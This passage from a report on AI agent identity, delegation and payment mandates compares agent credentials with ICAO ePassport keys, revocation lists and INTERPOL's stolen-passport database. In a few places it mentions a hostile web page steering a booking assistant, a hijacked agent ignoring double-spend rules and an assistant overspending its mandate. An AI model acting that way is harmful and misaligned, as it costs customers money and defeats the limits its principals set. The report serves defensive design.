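| Expires | 6 December, 09:00 | 5 December, 10:15 |
| May delegate | Once | No |

If the sub-agent tries to pay $870, D refuses, although C would have allowed it. If the assistant signs a grant for $1,200, its signature is valid, but D can see that C's limit was $900. The limit also prevents some of the damage from a hostile web page, which might persuade the assistant to buy the wrong flight but could not make it spend more than $900 on it.

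*Bounded Agents* (2026) calculates each agent's authority as the overlap between the previous party's authority and what the agent's own role allows. E's sub-agent might be allowed to pay up to $5,000 for other customers, but it could pay no more than $900 for this booking. Conventional software does the calculation, so a confused agent can't give itself more authority. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a check that starts with the last agent and works back to the original grant. The verifier repeats the whole check each time. The chain starts with the key of a policy engine, the software that decides on permissions. D would have to decide whether to trust B's policy engine, much as it would have to decide about B's other keys.

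OAuth does not guarantee such a chain. B's assistant could use an extension called token exchange to ask an authorisation server for a narrower token for E. But *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that the protocol's structure does not enforce this narrowing. A server could therefore issue a token with more authority than an intermediary had. The new token also doesn't show the whole chain. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no way to link several steps.

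Other token formats let the holder narrow a permission without contacting the issuer. In one of these, the macaroon, each new limit changes the signature:

- the issuer computes s₀ = HMAC(k, id), where HMAC is a hash that requires a secret key, k is the issuer's key and id identifies the token;
- the holder adds a limit c₁, computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), and passes on s₁ but not s₀.

The recipient can add further limits in the same way but can't remove c₁, because nobody can compute s₀ from s₁. Checking a macaroon requires k, so the format suits an airline that checks tokens it issued itself. Biscuits, a newer format, use public keys, so outsiders can check them too. South notes that fitting such tokens into existing web standards and revoking them after the holder has passed them on are still open problems.

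### One limit and two tickets

Narrowing every grant still doesn't keep C's total spending below $900. The assistant could give E's sub-agent and another payment service grants for $840 each. Both chains would be valid, so C could pay $1,680.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, explain that two sub-agents can have the same permission when only one of them may use what is left. The assistant could instead divide the $900, so that the shares never add up to more. Zhu and Wang show that this can fail too when a message gets lost. In the booking, it could happen like this:

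1. The assistant assigns $840 to E, and E sends the payment.
2. The reply gets lost. After a minute the assistant assumes that E has failed and takes the $840 back.
3. The assistant assigns the $840 to another payment service, which buys a ticket.
4. E's original payment goes through after all.

Their remedy is to set the money aside until there is authenticated evidence of what happened. The following sum must hold at all times:

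- available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

After the lost reply, $840 is in quarantine and only $60 is available, so the assistant can't buy a second ticket. But C may miss the flight if nobody can find out whether E paid.

Zhu and Wang prove that their method keeps spending within the limit, but the proof assumes that every payment passes through a gateway that follows the rules. They tested the method with model-checking software and simulated crashes, not with a payment network. D can't provide such a gateway by itself, because it doesn't see what the assistant buys from other airlines. C's bank or a card network is better placed, as long as C pays by card. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for organisations, which reserves part of the total limit before issuing a single-use credential for the purchase.

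### Signed purchase mandates

The payment industry has produced the most detailed answer to D's question. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, signed statements of what a customer has authorised. In the current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, one mandate covers what C wants to buy and another covers how C will pay. Each starts as an open mandate, which sets limits, and leads to a closed one for a particular purchase. If C isn't present when the assistant finds a fare, the procedure is roughly as follows:

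1. C approves the limits on a screen that no language model controls, and signs the open mandates. They contain the assistant's public key.
2. D sends the assistant a signed checkout with the flight and the price.
3. The assistant signs the closed mandates, which contain a hash of D's checkout.
4. C's payment provider compares the payment mandate with C's limits and, if they match, releases the means of payment.
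5. D checks the hash and C's limits before it completes the sale.

The parties also exchange signed receipts. If C later disputes the charge, D can show what C allowed, what D offered and what the assistant accepted.

*Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a companion framework that Mastercard developed with Google, sets out a chain from C's payment provider to C and from C to the agent. The provider's statement about C lasts about a year, C's permission between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's final approval about five minutes. Software can enforce limits on the amount and the seller, but descriptions such as a product's colour are only for information. The record might therefore include a wish for a quiet seat that nobody checks.

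Neither framework covers the whole booking. Mastercard's chain ends at one agent, and AP2 leaves delegation between shopping agents out of scope. AP2 does let any party have someone else perform its duties, so E could work as B's contractor. But D would then see only the assistant's key, with no record of the $840 limit the assistant gave E.

AP2's protection against double spending also has a weakness. It relies on the agent not to use the same open mandate for a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first failed. The protocol treats agents as potential attackers, and a hijacked agent might ignore this rule.

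EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has proposed a shared record called "Intent Services", where payment companies could register a customer's permission and look it up before, during and after a purchase. This would be useful for recurring purchases and for budgets that cover several sellers. EMVCo took comments on the draft until 30 September 2026. It may later work on ways to identify the agent itself, which it calls Know Your Agent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* notes that nobody has to adopt the proposal yet.

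AP2 and Verifiable Intent are at a similar stage. Google and Mastercard contributed them to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which announced the work on 28 April, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group turning the two frameworks into common specifications. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, describes AP2 as the way to define and communicate a customer's consent, and Verifiable Intent as the way to prove it.

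Other candidates include OpenAI and Stripe's protocol for agent checkouts and Visa's protocol for authenticating agents to merchants. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a winner, because there probably won't be one. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports an effort to connect the three companies' systems. D may therefore have to read several kinds of mandate, a problem that ICAO's common format was meant to prevent for passports.

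### Does a passport answer the wrong question?

One could object that D doesn't need an agent passport. A theatre admits whoever has a ticket, and a shop accepts cash from strangers. C could likewise give the assistant a single-use card number with a limit of $900. D would get its money without knowing anything about B, the model or the sub-agent. An elaborate credential for the assistant would then add work to provide information D doesn't need.

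The objection holds for many small purchases, but the card number works only because a bank has identified C and promised to pay. A mandate also depends on an identified grantor, so D has to know that the signing key belongs to C or that somebody reliable has checked this. AP2 accepts mandates signed by the user or by an agent provider on a trust list, so D or its payment company still has to decide which keys and providers to trust. Passport authorities solve this problem with national keys and Master Lists.

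So the passport model may be more useful for identifying C, or the bank that vouches for C, than for identifying the assistant. The mandate still has to include the assistant's own key, or a thief could use the mandate. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, asks for a verifiable identity for the agent, limits set by a person who can withdraw the agent's authority, and a way to trace each action to that person.

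ICAO's specifications also keep identity and permission in separate documents. Part 7 of Doc 9303 covers visas, which a state can protect with a signed barcode. ICAO also has a technical report on digital travel authorisations, which it plans to include in the ninth edition. Some states already issue electronic permissions with barcodes that other parties' systems can't read, so ICAO wants to encourage a common format. When Kenya issues a travel authorisation to a Peruvian, the authorisation refers to the passport that Peru signed. Kenya can change or cancel the authorisation without asking Peru to issue a new passport.

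C's mandate is also separate from the assistant's credential, but it differs from a visa, which is issued by the state that the traveller wants to enter. The equivalent of a visa would be D's decision to sell. C's mandate is closer to the letter that parents write for a child who travels alone, and Doc 9303 has no format for such letters. The passport standard therefore provides a good reason to keep the mandate separate from the credential, but it doesn't provide a design for the mandate, which is the document D needs most.

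### When an agent exceeds its mandate

AP2 and Verifiable Intent both treat dispute resolution as out of scope. Their records can show that the assistant broke C's limits, but who pays depends on contracts and the law. An earlier version of AP2 lists unclear liability among the problems agents create for payments. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate.

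Courts would therefore have to apply the older law of agency, which determines when one person (the principal) is bound by what another (the agent) does on their behalf. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by an act they never authorised if their conduct led a third party to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. Lawyers developed these rules for human agents, and South and colleagues consider it uncertain how they will adapt to software.

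A signed mandate would make such disputes easier to decide. If the assistant stays within C's limits, the mandate gives D good evidence that C agreed. If D saw a limit of $900 and still charged $1,400, it could hardly argue that it reasonably believed C had allowed the charge. The table roughly applies these principles to the booking, though contracts and consumer law could change each answer.

| What goes wrong | What the signed records show | Who would probably have the weakest case |
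|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays $1,400, and D had seen the $900 limit | D accepted a payment that C had not allowed | D |
| The assistant books the wrong day, but C's mandate gave no date | The purchase was within the mandate | C against D, though C may have a claim against B |
| The assistant has two services buy the same trip | Two valid chains, each within $900 | B |
| E's sub-agent pays without a grant from the assistant | No chain back to C | E, and D if it did not check |

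When a human agent claims authority that they don't have, many legal systems let the deceived party recover the loss from that agent. An AI agent has no money of its own, so D would have to recover the loss from B. An identity credential is also useful here, because D has to find the firm before it can sue.

In the best-known case, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay compensation. South and colleagues take the case as a sign that companies may be liable for their AI agents. The case supports holding B responsible for what its assistant tells C, and D responsible for what its own chatbot says. But it doesn't settle whether C must pay for a ticket that B's assistant should not have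 bought.

American law goes a little further. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, allows automated systems to form a contract without a person reviewing it. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with such a system may be able to undo the transaction if they had no reasonable way to correct the mistake. This could help C after typing the wrong date, but it is less clear whether it covers a mistake by the assistant. If the parties have agreed on a security procedure and one of them skips it and so misses an error, the other may be able to avoid the consequences. South and colleagues suggest that checking a chain of delegation could be such a procedure, which would give D a legal reason to check the mandate.

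Newer laws rule out some defences but don't specify who pays for an unwanted ticket. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. B could not use that defence there, but C would still have to prove the rest of the claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. It provides for compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for a flight booked on the wrong day.

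## Validity periods and revocation

Liability rules matter once airline D has sold an unwanted ticket. If customer C or firm B notices the problem earlier, they can prevent the sale by withdrawing the assistant's mandate or credential, but only if D finds out in time. Passport authorities also need to give timely notice of stolen passports and stolen signing keys, and they use a separate system for each.

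### Signing certificates and lost passports

Under ICAO's guidance, a state must issue a new revocation list at least every 90 days, and also whenever it revokes a signing certificate. The 90-day rule applies even to states that have revoked nothing, so a list can be empty. An empty list lets a border authority distinguish a state that has revoked nothing from one whose latest list hasn't arrived.

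The issuing state reports a lost passport to the Stolen and Lost Travel Documents (SLTD) database of INTERPOL, the international police organisation. According to INTERPOL's *SLTD database (travel and identity documents)*, the database also covers revoked documents, invalid documents and stolen blank documents. Only the country that issued a document can add it.

INTERPOL's *Rapport annuel de 2024* counts 133 million records in the database. Officials searched it 3.986 billion times that year, 11 percent more than in 2023, and found 272,306 matches, or one for about every 14,600 searches. INTERPOL's databases return results in half a second. Some matches involve the passport's rightful holder, who reported it lost, then found it and travelled with it. INTERPOL warns these travellers that the passport remains invalid and that officers will seize it.

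Few countries used the database at first. After flight MH370 disappeared in 2014 with users of stolen passports on board, INTERPOL complained that only a handful of countries made sure people with stolen passports didn't board international flights. iTnews' *Interpol warns use of passports database needs to improve* reported more than 800 million searches a year, about a fifth of the present figure. Airlines can now use a service called I-Checkit, which screens passports when customers book and passes any match to the police. AirAsia was the first to sign up, and Security Magazine's *Interpol to Allow Airlines to Check for Stolen Passports* reports that the airline would send INTERPOL only the passport number and the issuing country.

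Agent credentials likewise need to be revocable individually, separately from the certificate that signs them. If B could only cancel its signing certificate, D would have to reject all of B's agents because of one stolen key. ICAO has not yet settled how to revoke its own digital credentials after loss or theft. It reports that its latest policy on the Digital Travel Credential only outlines the guidance and protocols it still has to develop for this.

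### When a thief has the signing key

ICAO's *Doc 9303 Cryptographic Key Length Review* (2024) rates the theft of a signing key as a far greater threat than an attack on one passport's access control. Someone with a stolen signing key could certify any data as authentic, whereas compromising a single chip's keys endangers only the documents that use them.

Suppose a thief copies a key that Peru has used to sign 100,000 passports. Peru revokes the key's certificate and publishes a new revocation list. Border systems that download the list will reject the signatures on both the thief's forgeries and the 100,000 genuine passports. The systems can't separate the two by date of issue, because the thief can put any date on a forgery. MATTR's *How to revoke signing certificates*, a guide from a company that sells digital credential software, describes the same effect for mobile documents.

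Officers can still check the travellers' booklets and faces by hand, although automatic gates may turn the travellers away. If Peru could replace 2,000 passports a day, the last traveller would wait 50 days for a new one. This gives Peru a reason to delay the revocation, even though each day of delay helps the thief.

B's agents have no booklet to fall back on, but they could recover much faster. The thief has the issuer's key but not the agents' private keys, so the issuer can sign the same agents' public keys again with a new key. Software could replace 100,000 credentials in minutes if the issuer has reliable records of which ones were genuine. D would also need the new key's certificate before it could accept the replacements.

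### The cost of ten-year documents

Basic Access Control (BAC) is an old protocol that stops strangers from reading a passport chip by radio. The reader derives its key from the passport number, the date of birth and the expiry date. In its key length review, ICAO estimates how many combinations an attacker would have to try:

- a random nine-character number gives 46 bits, the date of birth 15 and the expiry date 12, so there are at most 2⁷³ combinations;
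- if the number contains only digits, it gives 29 bits, and the total falls to 2⁵⁶, about 100,000 times fewer.

The true figure is usually lower still, because many states don't number passports at random. An eavesdropper who records the data exchanged between a chip and a reader could try the combinations later and decrypt the holder's data. This threatens privacy but doesn't let anyone forge a passport, since the state's signature uses a different key.

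From 1 January 2028, states may not issue passports with Basic Access Control (BAC), and they must have existing ones out of circulation by 1 January 2038. In November 2025, ICAO's advisory group endorsed the same dates for 3DES, the cipher that BAC uses. Passport readers must support both until 2038, because a passport issued in December 2027 may still need them. The group could remove another algorithm, DSA, immediately because no state was using it.

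A mistake in a passport's chip can last as long as the passport. Several states have issued chips that include an anti-cloning check but lack the data a passport reader needs to run it. They can't correct the chips they have already issued, so the group endorsed a workaround for passport readers.

States face a much larger replacement in the future, because a quantum computer would break the signatures they use now. ICAO's *Quantum Safe Mechanisms for the Document Issuing PKI and Passive Authentication* (2025) examines how states could replace them. If an attacker used a quantum computer to obtain a state's key, revocation would help little, because the attacker could sign a false revocation list with that key.

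In May 2026 Hornek reported that ICAO was still specifying signatures that can resist a quantum computer. States have agreed to issue passports with these signatures by 2035 at the latest. A ten-year passport issued with a current signature in December 2034 would remain valid until December 2044. Interim measures under discussion include longer keys and five-year passports. A five-year passport issued on the same date would expire in December 2039. Longer keys would probably gain less time, because the quantum method for breaking current signatures remains efficient as keys grow.

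Agent credentials can avoid most of this delay. If they last a day, an old algorithm disappears from them a day after issuers stop using it. However, D's software must be able to verify the new signatures before issuers switch, and issuers must also replace their long-lived keys. Signed mandates are another exception, because D may need one as evidence years later. By then an attacker with a quantum computer might be able to forge a mandate with an old date, so D should ask a trusted third party to timestamp its records with a quantum-safe signature.

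### What a delay allows

A person with a stolen passport can cross only a few borders in a day, but an agent can act many times a second. If an agent makes r requests per second and its credential stays usable for t seconds after revocation, it can make N = r × t requests with the revoked credential. The table assumes ten requests per second and compares ICAO's interval with the settings in Entrust's *Certificate status checking*, which describes a commercial certificate service.

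| Credential stays usable for | Where such a delay could arise | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | A short-lived agent credential | 3,000 |
| 15 minutes | Entrust's limit for publishing an urgent revocation | 9,000 |
| 1 hour | A longer agent credential | 36,000 |
| 24 hours | Entrust's automatic publication | 864,000 |
| 7 days | The validity of an Entrust list that D has already downloaded | 6,048,000 |
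| 90 days | ICAO's longest interval between lists | 77,760,000 |

ICAO's interval between revocation lists is too long for AI agents. A border authority can reduce the delay by downloading new lists more often, but it may not know when a country such as Peru has published one early.

Most of these requests wouldn't be purchases, and C's $900 limit would still apply to those that were. But 36,000 requests are enough to hold and release every seat on a flight many times over, and a thousand copies of the agent would make 36 million. D can reduce r as well as t. For example, limiting an unfamiliar agent to one request per second would cut that agent's total for the hour to 3,600.

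The calculation also starts only when somebody withdraws the credential. The full period of misuse is the sum of four delays:

- T = t(notice) + t(decide) + t(publish) + t(refresh).

Faster revocation lists shorten only the last two delays. In the DigiNotar case, the false Google certificate was revoked 50 days after it was issued, and 48 of those days passed before the fraud came to light. B may therefore gain more from monitoring its assistant for odd behaviour than from cutting a credential's lifetime from ten minutes to five.

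### Short lives, lists and live queries

With short-lived credentials, the issuer can stop the assistant by not renewing them. D needs only an accurate clock and the issuer's public key. But if credentials last five minutes, the issuer must sign 288 a day for each running copy, and if the issuer's service fails for ten minutes, every agent that relies on it stops.

A status list lets credentials last longer. The issuer gives each credential a position i and signs a string of bits in which bit i is 1 if the credential is no longer valid. A list for a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes. Conventional revocation lists contain serial numbers and other details, and can reach 10 to 20 megabytes in large organisations, according to *Certificate revocation*, a guide from the software company ManageEngine. Either kind of list goes out of date between downloads. Evertrust, which also sells certificate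 software, points out that if the issuer publishes the list daily, verifiers could trust a stolen certificate for up to 24 hours after its revocation.

D can also ask the issuer at the moment of sale whether a credential is still valid. INTERPOL answers such queries in half a second, which suggests that this can work worldwide, but agents could produce far more queries than travellers do. The SLTD database handled 3.986 billion searches in 2024, or about 126 per second. If verifiers checked every request, 13 agents making ten requests per second each would exceed that rate.

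| | Short-lived credential | Status list | Live query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay | The credential's remaining life | Until D downloads the next list | Seconds |
| If the issuer's service fails | Agents stop when their credentials expire | D can use its last list for a while | D must refuse the agent or take a risk |
| What the issuer learns | When the agent renews | That D uses the list | Which agent D is checking, and when |

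D has to decide in advance what to do if it can't check whether a credential has been revoked. Microsoft's certificate login refuses access if it can't reach a revocation list it is supposed to check. This is the safe choice, but if D did the same, an outage at one issuer would stop sales to all the agents that issuer vouches for. If D accepted agents during an outage, a thief could try to cause one by flooding the issuer's service with traffic.

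The privacy difference matters most to C, because a series of live queries could reveal a whole trip to the issuer. The agent can avoid this by fetching a freshly signed status statement and passing it to D, so that D never contacts the issuer. In practice, such a statement is very similar to a short-lived credential.

D can use different methods for different tasks. A credential that lasts an hour is enough for fare searches, where a mistake does little harm. Before a purchase, C's bank could check the mandate live. The bank learns about the payment anyway, so the check would reveal little more about C.

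### Long tasks and derived authority

C might ask the assistant to watch fares for three weeks, which would take 504 renewals with hourly credentials. If the issuer automatically renews credentials for any program with the right key, a thief who has stolen the key can renew them as easily as B can. At each renewal, the issuer should at least check that B still lists the process as its own, and ideally also require fresh hardware attestation.

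Expiry doesn't help if D checks the credential only at login and then leaves the session open for hours. D should check again before each step that costs money. It also needs a rule for transactions that are still open when a credential is revoked. Suppose the assistant holds a seat at 9:10, and B revokes its credential at 9:20 because a thief got the key at 8:00. Entrust's revocation lists have a field for the date from which a certificate was invalid, which can be earlier than the date it was revoked. If B filled in a similar field, D could see that the hold came after the theft and cancel it. D must use its own record of when the request arrived, because the thief could backdate the signature.

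Sub-agents delay revocation further. In the earlier booking, the grant to E's sub-agent expired at 10:15. If C cancels at 9:30, that grant remains valid for another 45 minutes, so D must also check whether C's original grant is still valid. Every extra grant in the chain adds another service that could fail. A service that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If a chain depends on three such services and they fail at different times, it would be unusable for about 26 hours a year.

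The delays can also add up. Suppose that each party can exchange a valid five-minute token for a new one, and C withdraws permission just after the assistant receives the first. The assistant exchanges its token just before it expires, and E's sub-agent does the same. The three tokens together last almost 15 minutes, which allows 9,000 requests instead of 3,000. The remedy is to require that no token outlast the one it came from:

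- e₃ ≤ e₂ ≤ e₁, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the expiry times.

This rule limits the delay but provides no notice of a cancellation. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard for longer chains, so D has no agreed place to check whether C has changed plans.

Reid and colleagues observe that controls move beyond a company's reach as its agents start to deal with other organisations. B can stop the real assistant everywhere within seconds by shutting down its own server, but it can't shut down a thief's computer. B could warn the businesses in its assistant's records, but the thief may approach businesses that aren't in those records.

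A shared database of withdrawn agents would help, and it could start from INTERPOL's rules for lost and stolen passports. If only the issuer of a credential could report it, companies couldn't list their competitors' agents. Anyone checking an agent would need to submit only its identifier and the issuer's name, much as AirAsia submits a passport number and country. But an agent that gets a new identifier every hour would fill the database with useless entries, so it would be better to record things that last longer, such as an operator's key or a configuration with a known flaw.

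### Who may order a revocation

According to the PKI Consortium (2013), an industry group, either the owner of a web certificate or the authority that issued it can decide to revoke it. The owner may do so after learning that somebody else has had access to the private key. The authority may revoke the certificate if it discovers that it checked the applicant badly, that the applicant misled it, or that the owner broke their agreement.

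An agent has more parties behind it, and they may disagree. The simplest rule is that each party can withdraw only what it signed:

| Party | What it can withdraw | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| C | The mandate for this purchase | Cancel the assistant for B's other customers |
| B | The assistant's credential and its grants to sub-agents | Keep C's mandate alive after C cancels |
| The issuer | Its statement about B | Change C's mandate |
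| Provider A | Its statement about the model | Cancel B's credential |
| D | Nothing | Force others to refuse the assistant |

A similar rule applies to passports. Kenya can refuse entry to a traveller with a Peruvian passport, but only Peru can cancel the passport. For agents, the rule settles the simpler disagreements. If C cancels while B maintains that the fare is a good deal, C's decision should prevail for any payment that hasn't gone through.

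One party's decision can still affect the others. If the issuer withdraws its statement about B over an unpaid fee, C's mandate is still valid, but D no longer accepts the assistant that was supposed to use it. If the assistant has already booked the outward flight, C could be left without a way home. An issuer should therefore be allowed to revoke at once for a stolen key or fraud, but have to give notice first in a dispute about money.

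Issuers must also authenticate revocation requests, or a rival could shut down an agent with a forged email. An issuer that can't identify the sender can safely accept only requests signed with the agent's own private key. If someone other than the agent signed the request, the key is no longer secret and the credential should be revoked anyway.

### Wrongful revocation

An issuer may revoke B's credential because of a false report, a typing error or a wish to favour its own travel assistant. It often has to decide before it knows the facts. Let p be the probability that a thief has the key, L the loss from leaving the credential active for another hour, and W the loss from wrongly suspending B for that hour. Immediate action causes less expected harm if

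- p × L > (1 − p) × W.

If p is 10 percent, L is $90,000 and W is $5,000, waiting costs $9,000 on average and suspending B costs $4,500, so the issuer should suspend B. But the issuer itself may lose nothing by suspending B unnecessarily, which would give it little reason to count W. A contract that made the issuer pay for careless revocations would correct this, although it shouldn't have to pay for a reasonable mistake in an emergency.

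While the facts are unclear, temporary suspension is a better tool than permanent revocation because it would do less damage. A draft test by ETSI, a European standards body, requires that nobody be able to make a revoked certificate valid again. This stops an attacker from quietly putting a stolen key back into use, but it also means that B has to obtain a new certificate even if B is innocent. Short-lived credentials are easy to suspend because the issuer can pause renewals and start them again. The issuer could also let the assistant cancel or change existing bookings but not make new ones.

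B needs the same right of appeal as a firm whose application an issuer has refused, but with shorter deadlines, because it already has customers with bookings. In an emergency, someone who didn't make the first decision could review it within a day. In disputes over fees or compliance, the issuer could give two weeks' notice before acting. The outside reviewer could publish its decisions so that B could show its customers that the accusation was false.

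INTERPOL has an appeal body for its own files, the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files. People can ask it to disclose, correct or delete the data INTERPOL holds about them, or to reopen an earlier decision in light of new information. According to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024* (2026), the commission received 2,586 admissible requests in 2024, up from 975 in 2017. These requests concern all of INTERPOL's files. The journal, which a law firm publishes, attributes the growth mainly to a rise in police notices, not to passports.

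The three kinds of request would suit agent operators well, but the commission answers too slowly for them. It has four months to answer some requests and nine months to answer others, and it often misses these deadlines. A travel company that couldn't sell tickets for nine months would probably go out of business before it won its appeal.

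## Getting issuers to join and verifiers to check

Fair rules for revoking credentials matter only if agents have credentials and businesses check them. Passport authorities found it easier to issue chips than to get them checked. The United States required chips in many foreign passports for about 15 years before its border officers could verify the chips' digital signatures.

### The directory's slow growth

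ICAO's Public Key Directory, which distributes the data for authenticating ePassports, is voluntary and charges participants a fee. ICAO (2008) listed nine participants in April 2008, about a year after the directory opened: Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. ICAO (2019) counted 66 by July 2019. In March 2026, ICAO announced that 107 of its 193 member states had joined, and ICAO (2026) reports 110 participants in June.

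| Date | In the directory | Issuing ePassports | Directory members as a share of issuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | 9 | Roughly 28 or more | About a third at most |
| July 2019 | 66 | More than 140 | Less than 48% |
| March 2026 | 107 | More than 140 | Less than 77% |
| June 2026 | 110 | More than 140 | Less than 79% |

The 2008 issuer count is a rough minimum that includes only the United States and the 27 countries whose passports it required to have chips. The two 2026 figures may also cover slightly different things, because the participants include a few international organisations and two Chinese regions that run their own border controls.

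About five participants a year joined up to 2019, and a little more than six a year have joined since. At the recent pace, it would take about five more years for the 30 or more remaining issuers to join.

Joining the directory early was a poor bargain. Participants share its costs, and according to ICAO the fee falls as their number grows. If the total cost had stayed the same, each of the 110 participants would now pay about a twelfth of what each of the original nine paid, and would receive data from 109 others instead of eight.

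Besides paying the fee, a state has to review its laws, decide which agency does what, and build a national system that can exchange files with the directory. After signing the agreement to join, it has 15 months to connect. ICAO now pairs new participants with experienced ones who coach them, and it says people without expert training can use the system it introduced in March.

Directory membership also overstates how much checking takes place. A state can upload its own keys, which helps its citizens abroad, without installing other states' keys at its airports. ICAO still urges existing participants to "redouble their efforts" to make full use of the directory.

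### Why states issued chips

Part of the pressure on states came from the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO. Its Annex 9, on border formalities, contains both standards and recommended practices. A state must follow a standard or notify ICAO that it does something different, whereas a recommended practice is only advice.

Annex 9 made machine-readable passports compulsory, but a passport could meet that rule without a chip. ICAO only encouraged issuers to join the directory. In 2007 its Assembly urged all ePassport issuers to do so, and in 2008 an ICAO panel approved a recommended practice that they "should join".

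ICAO also sends auditors. According to ICAO, its security audits cover 23 standards in Annex 9, of which 21 belong to its plan for identifying travellers. A passport office can use an upcoming audit to argue for a bigger budget. But ICAO can't fine a state that fails, and a state can ignore recommended practices without failing any of the 23 standards.

Even a standard with a deadline may not affect the states that do the least checking. For example, the rule on the new encoding for face images set a deadline of 1 January 2026 for border systems, but only in states "implementing checks on eMRTDs" (ICAO's term for a category that includes ePassports). A state that had never checked a chip therefore had nothing to update. A similar rule for agents, such as a five-minute limit on revocation delays for airlines that check credentials, would add work for those airlines but require nothing of airlines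 that don't check.

The United States had a stronger means of persuasion. *Wyden, McCaskill Urge Customs and Border Protection to Turn On Anti-Forgery Features* (2018), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, explains that a 2002 law required chips in the passports of visitors under the Visa Waiver Program. Countries in the programme have had to issue such passports since 2007. A government that refused would have left its tourists and business travellers having to apply for visas, so it had a good reason to pay for the chips. But the European Union had adopted its own chip requirement in 2004, so the American rule was not the only reason countries added them.

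The American rule worked because it made issuing chips a condition of something that other countries wanted. It didn't require anyone to read them.

### The American delay

The 2010 GAO audit examined whether someone could enter the United States with an altered or forged passport chip. The Department of Homeland Security, which inspects passports at the border, could not fully verify the chips' digital signatures. GAO recommended that the department build the system and obtain the certificates needed to verify them, for both American and foreign passports.

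The department agreed, and in May 2010 it wrote that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), its border agency, would develop a system. In July 2011 CBP officials said they had studied the matter but had other priorities. They could easily have obtained the American certificates from the State Department, but hadn't done so because they had no software to use them. They also hadn't found a cost-effective way to collect certificates from other countries. The United States had been among the directory's first nine participants, but the directory did not yet distribute national certificates directly.

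In January 2014 the officials said they would not build the system. They had limited money and doubted that the extra security was worth the cost, since CBP already ran biometric and biographic checks on foreign visitors. Officers could compare the details in American passports with State Department records. GAO closed both recommendations as "not implemented".

CBP's argument was reasonable but incomplete. Checking the signature would have added the most for visa-waiver visitors who had never been to the United States before. A fingerprint could show that such a visitor was on a watch list, but CBP would have no earlier print with which to confirm the name in the passport.

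In February 2018, Senators Ron Wyden and Claire McCaskill asked CBP to work with the government's procurement agency to determine the true cost, and to produce a plan for authenticating ePassports by 1 January 2019. *Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security*, from Wyden's office, reports that CBP deployed its system in June 2022, more than three years after that date. By then, a ten-year passport issued in 2007 to meet the American requirement would have expired without an American officer ever checking its signature.

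Nearly five years after the senators' letter, CBP reported back to Wyden that it had validated more than three million passports from visa-waiver countries. It could check passports from every country in the programme except Andorra. The system had contributed to 12 arrests of people with fraudulent documents, whom officers took aside after it raised an alert.

Twelve arrests in three million checks is one for every 250,000 passports, which seems to support the officials who doubted the benefit. But it is hard to say whether CBP was wrong in 2014 without knowing how many forgers stayed away because they expected a check, how many of the 12 would have got through under the old procedure, and how much the system cost.

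### Who pays and who gains

CBP's decision also affected other countries. If forged Japanese passports fail at American airports, criminals have less reason to make them. Japan's passports become more trustworthy, Japanese travellers are safer from identity theft, and fewer forgeries reach Kenya. The United States pays for the software and the officers' time but gets only part of the benefit.

Airline D is in the same position with agents. Let q be the share of requests that are fraudulent, L_D the loss to D from each one, L_O the loss to everyone else, and k the cost of a check. If the check catches every fraud:

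- D saves money by checking if q × L_D > k;
- the check is worthwhile overall if q × (L_D + L_O) > k.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, each fraud costs D $50 in staff time and a customer's bank $850, and a check costs D two cents. The check saves D only half a cent on average, so D won't bother, even though it would save D and the bank nine cents between them. Liability rules like those for payment cards could correct this by moving the bank's loss to D whenever D skips the check.

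The issuer could also pay for the checking. ICAO points out that a state benefits when foreign border authorities validate its passports, and an issuer of agent credentials would benefit in the same way when airlines accept them. The issuer could give D free software for checking its credentials. D should make sure the software also accepts other issuers' credentials, or D may end up relying on one supplier.

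A further difficulty is that issuers and verifiers wait for each other. Suppose firm B would earn an extra $20,000 a year if every airline gave faster service to agents with credentials, and that a credential costs $2,000. D would save $100,000 a year if every agent had one, and the checks would cost $30,000. If the benefits grow in proportion to adoption:

- B applies once more than 10 percent of airlines check, because v × $20,000 > $2,000 when v > 0.1;
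- D starts to check once more than 30 percent of agents have credentials, because a × $100,000 > $30,000 when a > 0.3.

If both shares are 5 percent, neither company acts, although both would profit if everybody took part. Somebody has to push one of the shares past its threshold. The American visa rule did this for passports, since nearly all visitors under the programme eventually carried passports with chips. CBP still didn't check the chips, because it thought doing so would save little even with every passport included. An agent scheme therefore has to give D a reason to check as well as B a reason to apply.

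### Who writes the passport rules

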